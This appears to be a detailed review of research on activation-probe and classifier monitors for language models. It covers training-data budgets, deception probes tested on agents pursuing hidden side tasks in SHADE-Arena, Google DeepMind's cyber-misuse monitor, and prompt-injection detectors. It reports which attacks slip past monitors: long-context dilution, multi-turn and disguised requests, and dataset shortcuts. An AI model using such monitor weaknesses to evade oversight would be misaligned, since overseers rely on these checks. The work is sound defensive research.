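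The choice of generator mattered more for the instruction concept. With 590 training examples, the probe scored 0.93 using data from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.88 using data from Llama-3.3-70B. With 80 examples, the Llama data gave the better score, 0.80 compared with 0.72. A developer who compared the generators in a small pilot would therefore have picked the one that did worse with 590 examples.

More elaborate methods did not change the order of the concepts. In one, a model generated conversations that the probe misclassified in each of ten rounds, and Checkervarty retrained the probe after each round. With the detailed description of the test sets, this raised AUROC by 0.12 for instruction, 0.05 for high-stakes and less than 0.01 for harmful. However, no probe ended with a higher AUROC than the best one trained on ordinary prompted data.

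Filtering these adversarial sets for telltale words made no measurable difference either. Checkervarty's sets already paired each adversarial example with a minimally edited opposite, which leaves fewer words that give the label away, so this result doesn't show that the filter McKenzie and colleagues used was useless.

### Why some monitors need more

The instruction concept might need more data because it has six kinds of conversation while the others have four, or because each kind is harder to learn. Checkervarty used a coverage test to distinguish these explanations. Every training example is tagged with the test set it imitates. For each kind of conversation, he trained probes on examples of that kind alone, on the whole training set, and on everything except that kind, then scored all three on the matching test set.

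He also measured transfer, by training a probe on one kind and scoring it on training examples of the other kinds. Finally, he repeated the whole test with real examples, meaning conversations from the same sources as the test sets. These are the medians, with generated data before the slash and real data after it:

| | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, one kind alone | 7 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 11 / 17 |
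| Half-gain size, whole set | 8 / 16 | 18 / 20 | 117 / 75 |
| Share of the gain left without the tested kind | 95% / 95% | 90% / 76% | 67% / 51% |
| Transfer to other kinds (AUROC) | 0.98 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.75 | 0.80 / 0.59 |

The whole-set figures for generated data come from separate fits, some using as few as two training examples, so they are not directly comparable with the medians of 22, 22 and 164.

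For every concept, the probe needs about 7 to 11 generated examples to learn a single kind. Concepts differ in how much learning one kind helps the probe detect the others. A probe that recognises high stakes in a chatbot conversation can usually do so in a medical record too, but a probe trained on real examples of needless refusals did little better than chance on every other kind of instruction failure. Most examples in a mixed set of instruction failures therefore do little to help the probe detect any one kind.

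On generated data, the instruction set needed about ten times as many examples as the other two concepts. Harder kinds account for a factor of about 1.6, and poor transfer accounts for the remaining factor of 6. On real data, harder kinds account for a factor of about 1.7 and poor transfer for a factor of about 2.6.

Transfer was better on generated data than on real data for all three concepts, possibly because different kinds of conversation are more alike when the same model writes them all. A developer who measures transfer only on generated data may therefore overestimate transfer on real data.

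Performance also levelled off at a lower AUROC with generated data than with real data. Real examples of a single kind brought the AUROC to at least 0.99 on every test set. With generated examples of one kind, the median level was 0.84 for instruction and about 0.95 for the other two concepts. Adding more examples of the same quality did not close this gap, but a better prompt sometimes did. Checkervarty compared five long prompts, written by Claude Opus 5, for the failure in which an assistant answers an earlier question again in a chat. The resulting probes differed by up to 0.23 in AUROC. Claude had read the test files before writing the prompts, so a developer without such files may not do as well.

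Short prompts often worked about as well as detailed ones. Checkervarty also wrote a short prompt for each test set, with one sentence describing the situation and one describing each label. On eight of the 14 sets, the resulting probes scored within 0.03 of those from the detailed prompt. The probes did worst where the short prompt left out a feature that the label depends on.

### A procedure for setting the budget

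A developer can use the coverage test before collecting any traffic:

1. Write down the $K$ kinds of conversation that the monitor should handle.
2. Generate a few dozen examples of each kind, half of them unsafe, and tag each one with its kind.
3. Train a probe on one kind and score it on the examples of each other kind. Repeat this for every kind and take the typical AUROC, $T$.
4. Estimate how many times more examples the mixed set needs than a single kind does:

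$$\hat{R} = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

$\hat{R}$ is 1 when transfer is perfect ($T = 1$) and $K$ when transfer is no better than chance ($T = 0.5$), because every kind then needs its own examples.

Suppose the developer of the email monitor lists six kinds of attack, and each has a half-gain size of 10. With a $T$ of 0.95, $\hat{R}$ is 1.5 and the mixed set has a half-gain size of 15. With a $T$ of 0.7, $\hat{R}$ is 4 and the half-gain size is 40. If $k$ is 1, reaching 90% of the gain takes about 135 examples in the first case and 360 in the second.

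The formula came within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of the 14 test sets on real data, but for only 8 of 13 on generated data. For the instruction concept, it estimated 3.0 from generated data, while the measured median was 6.3. A developer who has only generated data should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum.

To decide which kinds need more data, a developer can give every kind a few dozen examples, then double the data for one kind at a time and see whether the score for that kind still rises. This is safer than relying on transfer, which means adding data for the kinds on which probes trained on the other kinds score badly. Transfer separated the three concepts, but within the instruction concept it did not predict which test sets needed more data.

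The study has other limits. It is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its ordering of concepts is based on only three concepts. For about a third of the fitted curves, the uncertainty range of the half-gain size spans more than a factor of ten. The "real" examples come from public datasets, not a deployed system's traffic, and some contain model-written text. Checkervarty also used real labelled examples to decide when to stop training on generated data, so a developer without such examples might get worse results.

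The tests also measured only AUROC, on sets with equal numbers of both classes. A monitor with a good AUROC can still have a high miss rate at a usable threshold. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.91, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best one caught only 43% of high-stakes cases. Reaching a low miss rate at such a threshold could take many more examples than the half-gain size suggests.

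### Responses from other models

In use, an activation probe reads the monitored model's activations while that model writes its own reply. In training, the model often processes another model's reply, and its activations may differ, a problem that text classifiers don't have. Checkervarty's results don't show whether this matters, because his test conversations came from existing datasets.

The effect seems to depend on the behaviour. Checkervarty, Kirch and colleagues (2026) studied probes trained on such borrowed responses and found that the way of generating data matters most for behaviours defined by the intent behind a response, and less for those visible in the wording.

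Deception would normally belong to the first group. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) train probes to detect statements that the model believes are false, which avoids the need to judge intent. Most of the falsehoods in their training data contradict something earlier in the conversation, such as a search result. The labels for these falsehoods depend only on the text, so the same examples can train probes for many models.

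The FIBS dataset contains 163,016 conversations in 28 groups. About three quarters add a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a yes-or-no reply to an existing conversation. The original answer can be honest or deceptive, and so can the reply. This gives four combinations, so a probe cannot succeed by treating every "yes" as a lie.

Another 18% come from groups in which models produced the lies themselves, for example in deception games or under instructions to lie. The researchers added responses from other sources to these groups to keep a probe from using a response's origin as a shortcut. They balanced the labels exactly, controlled for length, and capped each group at 8,000 conversations. By comparing the labels with those from Claude Fable 5, they estimated that about 0.7% were wrong.

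The models that the probes monitor wrote almost none of the responses. The largest share was 3%, from one of the Qwen models. Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the probes on agents' own actions in SHADE-Arena, where an agent works on an ordinary task and sometimes also on a hidden one from the researchers. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. More training data improved the results.

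Borrowed responses were therefore good enough in this setting, but the test favoured them because the probe reads supplied text in use as well as in training. After each step, the monitoring system asks the agent whether it did anything the user had not asked for, and fills in the answers "yes" and "no" itself. The score is the difference between the probe's readings for the two answers. Training on borrowed responses might harm the performance of a probe that reads the agent's own words more.

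Responses borrowed from another model are harder to label when a lie concerns the model itself. If two models both deny having a hidden goal, the same denial can be true for one and false for the other. A developer training on such cases has to establish what each model believes and cannot reuse one model's labels for another.

### Adding a few real examples

Even a small number of real examples can improve a probe trained on synthetic data. McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on their synthetic set, then continued training it on conversations from the same sources as their tests. Half of these conversations were high-stakes. The sources included chatbot conversations, medical notes and dialogues between doctors and patients. For comparison, they trained other probes on the same conversations alone.

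Adding just 32 of these conversations improved the probe, and adding more made it outperform a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the best of the prompted models. The synthetic data helped most when there were few real examples, but still helped when there were 256. Training on the synthetic data first and then on the real data worked slightly better than training on both together. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test conversations, so part of the improvement may come from learning how GPT-4o judges each source.

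Checkervarty's measurements show roughly how many real examples it takes to match a given number of synthetic ones. On Gemma-3-27B, probes trained on 590 synthetic examples from the detailed prompt had an average AUROC of 0.89 for harmful replies, 0.84 for instruction and 0.93 for high-stakes. Probes trained only on real examples did at least as well with no more than 80, 110 and 170 examples respectively.

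Real threats can still take a lot of searching to find. Of the 32 conversations that McKenzie and colleagues added, 16 were high-stakes. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a threat, finding 16 threats would require searching about 160,000 conversations.

Real harmless examples are much easier to get than real threats, but if every threat in the training data is synthetic, the monitor can again use writing style as a shortcut. Keeping synthetic harmless examples does not fix this, because every example that looks real is still labeled harmless. The developer also needs some threats written by people, such as attacks by experts.

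## How Google DeepMind chose data for its cyber-misuse monitor

Google DeepMind built its monitor for cyberattack requests from recorded traffic, prompts chosen by security experts and synthetic conversations. Kramár and colleagues published separate error rates for each kind of prompt, so readers can see how the choice of data affected the results. All their monitors process the user's input, not Gemini's answer.

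### The nine test sets

The team measured false alarms on the four harmless test sets and misses on the five that contain attacks. The splits share no prompts, so "Yes" in the table means that the team used other prompts of the same kind for training or to set the threshold.

| Test set | Type | Source | In training | For the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Harmless | User traffic, Gemini training data | Yes | Yes |
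| Short hard negatives | Harmless | Security experts | Yes | No |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Harmless | Synthetic conversations | Yes | No |
| Ordinary long prompts | Harmless | Coding traffic plus public code | No | No |
| Short attacks | Attack | Security experts | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Attack | Synthetic conversations | Yes | No |
| Long attacks | Attack | Harmful requests plus public code | No | No |
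| Known jailbreaks | Attack | Published jailbreaks, applied to the short attacks | No | No |
| Disguised requests | Attack | Model-written versions of the short attacks | No | No |

The training set had only 3,175 examples, of which 1,928 were short attacks, 1,206 were ordinary short prompts and 41 were multi-turn. The published counts don't list hard negatives separately, so the 1,928 short attacks may include some.

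### Why the team kept Google products apart

The team took its training traffic from a different Google product than the rest of its traffic because it wanted a distribution shift between training and testing. Traffic from a single product may share features, such as a standard instruction at the start of every prompt. The attacks came from experts rather than from that product, so a probe could learn to treat the instruction as a sign that a prompt is harmless. Testing on the same product would hide this shortcut. Prompts from a second product don't contain the instruction, so a probe that relied on it would probably raise more false alarms on them.

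The team set the threshold on non-coding prompts, so they did not tune it to the coding prompts in the test. The test is demanding because coding prompts resemble cyberattack requests more than most other traffic does. The probe that the team selected for further study flagged 0.7% of the coding prompts. Its false-alarm rate on all of Gemini's traffic may well be lower, but calculating it would require knowing what share of that traffic is coding prompts and testing the probe on the rest.

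### Why hard negatives matter in this field

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that the same AI abilities help defenders fix weaknesses and attackers exploit them. This makes cybersecurity a difficult field for a misuse monitor. The experts' hard negatives include questions about past security incidents, requests to check code for weaknesses, and questions from learners on security training platforms. A random sample of traffic would contain few of these.

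Labelling such requests takes expertise. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three reviewers examined 300 cybersecurity requests and kept only the 150 they all agreed on. Whether a request was acceptable often depended on details it left out, such as whether the user had permission to test the system. Kramár and colleagues suspect that wrong labels explain some of the errors in their results.

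Without hard negatives, a probe may learn to recognise vocabulary and phrasing. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained a probe to separate malicious prompts from ordinary instructions. The probe correctly classified 99.0% of the malicious prompts, but only 24.4% of harmless prompts that resembled them. Testing it only on malicious prompts and ordinary instructions would have made it look almost perfect.

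The selected Gemini probe was trained on hard negatives but still flagged 6.71% of the ones in the test set, nearly ten times its rate on ordinary coding prompts. The published rates for this test set correspond to whole numbers out of 149, so 6.71% probably means 10 false alarms, and the true rate could be from about 3% to 12%. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not trained on the experts' examples, flagged 14.09% of the same hard negatives.

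### Building prompts of a million tokens

Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several complete programs. The team could not find enough long attacks in traffic, or at any rate did not use any, and built its long prompts from short ones:

1. Take a coding prompt from the ordinary short test set.
2. Ask Gemini to name public code repositories with related content.
3. Keep the repositories whose licences permit reuse.
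4. Add their code before or after the prompt until it is close to the maximum length.

The resulting prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. The team built the long attacks similarly from a separate collection of harmful requests, placing each request at the start, at the end or before the last repository. Both classes contain large amounts of public code, so the monitor can't infer the label from length or the presence of code.

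These prompts only partly imitate real ones. People also paste in documents, logs and earlier conversations, and a real attacker's request might concern the code around it. The team also had to remove 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because they contained requests that matched the short training data, which left 436. Most of the published miss rates for long attacks correspond to whole numbers of misses out of 231, so the final test probably used about 231 attacks. If some requests appeared in more than one position, there were even fewer independent cases.

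### Why most probes trained only on short prompts

Training a probe requires the activations for every token of every training example. One prompt of 900,000 tokens produces as many activation vectors as 900 prompts of 1,000 tokens. The long training data did not fit in the processors' memory, even on a large cluster, so the team had to write software that moved it in and out during training. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

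The team would have had to repeat this extra work many times, because it trained each design from 100 random starting points and an automated search tried about 2,500 designs.

For these reasons, all but one of the probes were trained only on short prompts. The exception was an attention probe, which averages the tokens' scores using learned weights. The table compares it with an attention probe trained only on short prompts, the linear probe that weights all tokens equally, and the selected probe. False-alarm rates come first, then miss rates.

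| Test set | Linear, short training | Attention, short training | Attention, long prompts added | Selected, short training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Short hard negatives | 11.41% | 10.07% | 7.04% | 6.71% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 8.20% | 3.28% | 4.92% | 11.48% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.17% | 1.23% |
| Short attacks | 13.69% | 9.98% | 9.40% | 8.58% |
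| Multi-turn attacks | 63.32% | 35.91% | 29.34% | 26.25% |
| Long attacks | 99.13% | 87.88% | 1.34% | 3.03% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.40% | 3.33% | 2.41% |
| Disguised requests | 47.56% | 43.39% | 35.50% | 42.46% |

The linear probe missed 99.13% of long attacks, though its 13.69% miss rate on short attacks looks usable. The attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks after training on short prompts and 1.34% after training that included long ones.

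### How averaging hides a short attack

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the average score of a prompt's tokens is above 0. Each token of a 200-token attack scores 10, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt with 300 other tokens, the average is 3.4 and the monitor raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the harmless code around the same attack lowers the average to about −1, almost the same as for a harmless prompt, so the monitor raises no alarm.

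Learned weights help only if they are extreme enough. If the attention probe gives each attack token 100 times the weight of any other token, the short prompt scores 9.8 but the long one still scores −0.8. The ratio would have to be about 450 for the long prompt to raise an alarm. A ratio of 100 is already more than enough for short prompts, so the probe is more likely to learn a larger one if its training data includes long prompts.

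The selected probe avoids the problem by scoring small pieces of the prompt separately. It computes a weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

$$s = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. The full probe uses ten sets of weights and scores. In the example, the best window lies inside the attack and scores 10, however much code surrounds it. The probe can therefore be trained on short prompts and still find an attack in a long one. It missed 3.03% of the long attacks.

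Taking a maximum creates the opposite risk, because a long harmless prompt has more chances to produce one high score. If each of 900,000 windows had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of passing the threshold, about 9% of harmless prompts of that length would raise an alarm. Kramár and colleagues tested a variant of the attention probe that used the highest token value for each set of weights instead of an average. It missed none of the long attacks but flagged 43.97% of ordinary long prompts. If the team had built long attacks but no long harmless prompts, this variant would have appeared to make no errors on long inputs.

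He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied this weakness in monitors for chemical and biological weapons. They found that harmless expert text caused false alarms even when the training data contained plenty of harmless text from the field, which they attribute to scoring rules under which a few tokens can determine the result. Their probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows instead of using only the highest, and trains on harmless examples with a penalty for isolated spikes. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it raised the share of attacks caught by 35.55% relative to a strong existing probe. However, their weapons-related conversations averaged about 3,000 tokens, so the result may not hold for prompts 300 times as long.

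Monitors that read text can also do worse on long inputs. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite monitor missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones, although the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only 6.06% of the long ones. Martin and Roger found in *Classifier Context Rot* that current frontier models overlook more dangerous actions by coding agents as transcripts get longer. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven language models were near-perfect monitors on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results did not predict the drop.

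### More representative data or a different design

Kramár and colleagues compare the two remedies by test error, a weighted average of the nine error rates. The attention probe with long training data scored 2.38%. They compare it with a probe trained only on short prompts, which scored 2.53%. A variant of the selected probe, also trained only on short prompts, scored 2.50%, but the team did not focus on it because its error bars were far wider.

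| | Long prompts in training | New design, short training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Attention | Found by AlphaEvolve |
| Test error | 2.38% | 2.53% |
| Long attacks missed | 1.34% | 4.76% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 1.17% | 1.72% |
| Relative training cost | 22 | 1 |

AlphaEvolve found the design that scored 2.53%. In this system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. The selected probe, which people designed, scored 2.64%. The cost in the table covers training one probe and excludes the search for the design.

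AlphaEvolve's result also depended partly on long data. The search never trained a probe on long prompts, but it used some to score designs, so it could favour those that handled long prompts well. The comparison with the selected probe is less affected by this, although the team chose that probe after seeing the test results.

The difference on long attacks is small in absolute terms. The selected probe's 3.03% miss rate corresponds to 7 misses out of 231, which is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 6%. The rate for the attention probe trained on long prompts is consistent with about 3 misses in a slightly smaller test set, or a true rate between roughly 0.3% and 4%. These ranges overlap, so the test does not establish which remedy works better on long attacks, but it does show that both work far better than an attention probe trained on short prompts.

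One advantage of training on long prompts is that the developer doesn't need to know why the probe fails. To fix the probe by changing its design, the developer must correctly identify the cause, in this case that averaging dilutes the signal, and the change helps only with failures that have this cause. The new design may not help when training and test prompts are similar in length. On public datasets with training and test examples from the same source, the plain attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983 and the windowed design 0.979.

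Other attempts to design probes that tolerate a shift have had mixed results. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) expresses activations relative to a set of reference examples. This raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75 for a probe trained on one set of maths problems and tested on another. For probes that imitate a safety classifier, the average AUROC under such shifts was 0.78 with or without this method.

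A developer who uses either remedy still needs long test prompts. Testing on short prompts alone would not have shown that the linear and attention probes failed on long ones or that the windowed probe succeeded. Testing on long prompts is also easier than training on them, because each worker can score its share of the prompts separately. Kramár and colleagues did not report a probe that combined the windowed design with long training data.

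### Multi-turn and disguised requests

Neither remedy solved the problem for multi-turn attacks or disguised requests. The attention probe with long training data missed 29.34% of multi-turn attacks, the selected probe 26.25% and the AlphaEvolve design 32.05%. On disguised requests, they missed 35.50%, 42.46% and 27.61%, respectively. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash did better but still missed 13.51% of multi-turn attacks and 20.65% of disguised requests.

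Some probes had low miss rates on multi-turn attacks because they flagged most conversations about security. A linear probe that uses the highest value of a running average missed only 5.41% of these attacks, but it flagged 75.41% of the harmless multi-turn conversations (the hard negatives). The published rates suggest that there were only 61 of these hard negatives, but they were enough to reveal the problem.

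The probes may perform poorly on multi-turn attacks partly because only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn. Checkervarty's coverage tests suggest that a probe may need more training examples of any kind of input it handles badly. Kramár and colleagues did not test whether a few hundred more multi-turn examples would help. The training data also contained no disguised requests, so the results don't show how much adding them would help.

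Disguising a harmful request by rewriting it can make it harmless, so the team used a model to judge whether Gemini's answer to the rewritten request was still harmful. Without this check, some of the monitor's apparent misses might have been correct decisions.

### How far the results can be trusted

The main results cover one field and one monitored model. The long and multi-turn sets are partly or wholly synthetic, and some of the large test sets contain much less independent evidence than their size suggests. For example, the 17,108 jailbreak prompts are versions of about 431 short attacks, with roughly 40 versions of each.

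The published error bars are wide. For probes, they show how much the result would vary if the team trained another 100 versions and again picked the one that did best on the threshold data, but they leave out the uncertainty from a small test set. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, they show only the uncertainty from the size of the test set. Neither covers attacks unlike those in the nine sets. The differences between the selected probe and the AlphaEvolve design are not statistically significant, but both clearly beat the linear probes.

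The test error weights each kind of error by how much the team cares about it, not by how often each kind of prompt occurs, so it isn't the share of prompts that the monitor would get wrong in use. The attention probe trained on short prompts scored 3.53%, about one percentage point worse than the version trained with long prompts, although it missed nearly nine in ten long attacks. The stated weights also don't reproduce the published scores. Applying them to the error rates for each kind of prompt gives about 3.9% instead of 2.38% for the attention probe trained with long prompts, and 4.2% instead of 2.53% for the AlphaEvolve design.

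The separate rates are more useful for planning. If the selected probe flags 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, a million such prompts will produce about 7,000 false alarms before any second check. Estimating how many attacks it would miss requires weighting the miss rate for each kind of attack by that kind's share of real attacks. Kramár and colleagues publish neither those shares nor error rates from the Gemini products that now use such probes.

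## Splitting data so that tests expose shortcuts

Kramár and colleagues trained and tested on traffic from different Google products because a monitor can score well by recognising where an example came from. Suppose the developer of the email monitor starts with 1,000 harmless office emails and 1,000 attacks that people typed into a chatbot. Every email has a subject line, and none of the chat prompts do. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the subject line is missing classifies all 2,000 examples correctly. If the developer shuffles the examples, trains on 80% and tests on the other 20%, the AUROC is a perfect 1. But the assistant reads only email, so real attacks will have subject lines and the monitor will miss all of them.

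The missing subject line is a shortcut, and a larger test from the same two collections would give the same perfect score. To expose it, the developer needs only a few dozen test cases that break the link between source and label, such as attacks inside emails. Real datasets also differ in less obvious ways, such as length, punctuation and the templates their creators used, and a monitor can rely on differences that no developer thought to check.

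### Holding out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) examines how much this inflates test scores, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract hidden information, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in text an AI agent will read. Fomin merged two similar datasets for testing, which left 17. Six contain only attacks, five contain only harmless text and six contain both. A monitor can label every prompt in the 11 single-class datasets correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from.

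Fomin trained linear probes on this collection and tested them in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, and tests on each part a probe trained on the other four. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains a probe on every dataset except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. The AUROC was much lower in the second test:

| Monitored model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
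|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded scores for the smallest model imply nearly 17.

Six of the datasets come with official test sets, which share their sources with the training data. The Llama-3.1-8B probe scored 0.997 on these test sets, so they did not expose its shortcuts. When Fomin held out each dataset entirely from training, accuracy on these six was 1 to 25 points lower. One of the six is the Enron collection of office emails. A probe whose training data included other Enron emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of them, compared with 17.4% for a probe trained without any.

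Among the datasets that contain only attacks, the miss rate ranged from 1% for InjecAgent, which plants instructions in the outputs of an agent's tools, to 57% for HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. These rates differ between models, and the probe for Qwen-3.5-2B missed every InjecAgent attack.

The average gap understates the problem because it includes several harmless collections that were easy in both tests. On five of the mixed datasets, accuracy fell by 12.5 points on average. The AUROC of 0.912 may make the problem look worse than it is, because it compares scores across datasets that were each scored by a different probe. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the AUROC can fall even when each probe ranks its own dataset well.

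Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, and published the paper at a workshop on agents at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Zenity's commercial interest could matter for the paper's comparison of its probes with rival products. It matters less for the main finding, which lowers the score of Fomin's own probes.

### Features that depend on a single dataset

A separate classifier identified which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A probe could therefore use a prompt's source as a shortcut, but the classifier's accuracy doesn't show that one does. To look for these shortcuts, Fomin trained probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often interpret these features, for example as signs of role-play.

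Each feature $j$ has a weight $w_j$ in the probe trained on all the data and a weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ in the probe trained without dataset $i$. Fomin defines the feature's retention as the lowest ratio between the two:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here is a made-up example with three datasets, in which A is a collection of harmless office emails:

| Feature | Weight, all data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
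|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email header | −2.0 | −0.2 | −1.9 | −2.1 | 0.1 |
| Demand to override earlier instructions | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The email header counts as strong evidence of harmlessness only because of dataset A, and it loses nine tenths of its weight when that dataset is left out. The demand to override instructions keeps at least 80% of its weight whichever dataset is left out. Without dataset B, exclamation marks become evidence for the opposite label.

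Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, shortcuts made up 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

Low retention does not prove that a feature is a shortcut. If only one dataset contains attacks through tool outputs, a feature that correctly detects them will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. A shortcut can also have high retention. Two collections of office emails would support the same shortcut, so leaving out one would barely change the shortcut's weight. When Fomin deleted all 14 suspected shortcuts from the Llama probe, the AUROC changed by only 0.1 points because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap.

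Fomin also tried seven standard corrections, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last one in the table on Gemma-3-27B:

| Correction | Change in accuracy on held-out datasets |
|---|---|
| Penalise the probe for using information that identifies the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight examples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
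| Weight them by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Give each family of attacks equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance harmless and malicious examples in each dataset | 0.0 |
| Delete the suspected shortcut features | +0.7 |

None came close to closing the gap, though Fomin did not tune them exhaustively. Removing the 16 directions raised accuracy on a dataset of email attacks by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. So some of the directions that identify a dataset seem to help identify threats too, which is plausible if most attacks of one kind come from one dataset. Reweighting or filtering the same examples can achieve little when source and threat nearly always occur together.

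### Matched pairs

A developer can separate source from threat by adding harmless examples that match the attack examples in everything but the attack, like the two invoices in the section on synthetic data. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested this on probes that check what an agent has just read. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a bank, an office workspace, Slack and a travel booking service, and collected about 23,000 runs for each of six open models.

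The usual test of probes for injected text uses moments just after the agent has read an injection as positive cases, and other moments in the same attacked runs as negative cases. The positive cases therefore come at particular points in the conversation and tend to follow longer tool outputs. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers that describe only position and length. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects injections.

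The researchers then built matched cases for each attack and retrained the probes on data that included clean twins, look-alikes, plain-text attacks and other moments from runs without an attack. No probe trained on the harmless instructions. The table shows the median alarm rate across the six models for each kind of case, at a threshold of 0.5. "Seen" means the probe trained on different tasks from the same applications, and "new" means it trained on two of the four applications and was tested on the other two.

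| Test case | Alarm wanted | Seen, usual data | Seen, matched data | New, usual data | New, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin: the same moment without the injected text | No | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Look-alike: a harmless notice formatted like an injection | No | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | No | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Plain-text attack: the attacker's request without the formatting | Yes | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

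Part of the improvement comes from a different method of fitting the probe. With the new method and the usual data, probes in seen applications still flagged 59% of clean twins and 95% of look-alikes, so most of the improvement comes from the change in data.

Matched harmless examples help more than unmatched ones. In a comparison that changed only the training data, adding clean twins lowered the alarm rate on other clean twins from 57% to 22%. Adding the same number of harmless moments from other points in the conversations lowered it only to 45%. Training on clean twins did little to reduce alarms on look-alikes, where the rate was still 89%. Adding look-alikes to the training data lowered that rate to 12%.

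The matched data did not help everywhere. In new applications, the retrained probe missed 42% of plain-text attacks. Kale and Vishwanath then set a separate threshold for each new application so that 1% of its normal tool outputs raised an alarm. At those thresholds, the usual probe caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the retrained probe caught 74%. The shortcut causes fewer false alarms at thresholds this strict because most clean twins score below them.

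In applications it had been trained on, the retrained probe also flagged 49% of harmless notices written in two other injection formats, because the harmless look-alikes in its training data all used one format. AgentDojo may contain another shortcut. It reuses the same attacker account throughout each application, so a probe tested on applications from its training data could be relying on the account.

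### Overlap between training and test data

A developer who downloads a finished detector can't control how its makers split the data, and may not know what it trained on. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen released detectors of prompt injection on AgentDojo, on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and on BIPIA, which hides attacks in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

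For the two agent benchmarks, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without a language model, so the outputs were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks in the data, replayed the same calls and labelled every output that changed as an attack. The table shows the share of attacks that four of the detectors caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
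|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

Liu used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well the rankings of all fifteen agreed across benchmarks. The correlation was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. False-alarm rates were more stable, with a correlation of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks. A team could therefore learn something useful about false alarms even from a benchmark whose detection scores are a poor guide to the team's own product.

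PIGuard scored high on BIPIA because it had trained on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for the first 80 characters of each attack and found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half, but none from the test half. Although the test half was a fair test by the usual standard, its attacks come from the same generator as the training attacks and appear in the same kinds of emails and tables. Testing on the test half alone lowered PIGuard's detection rate only from 97.9% to 95.1%.

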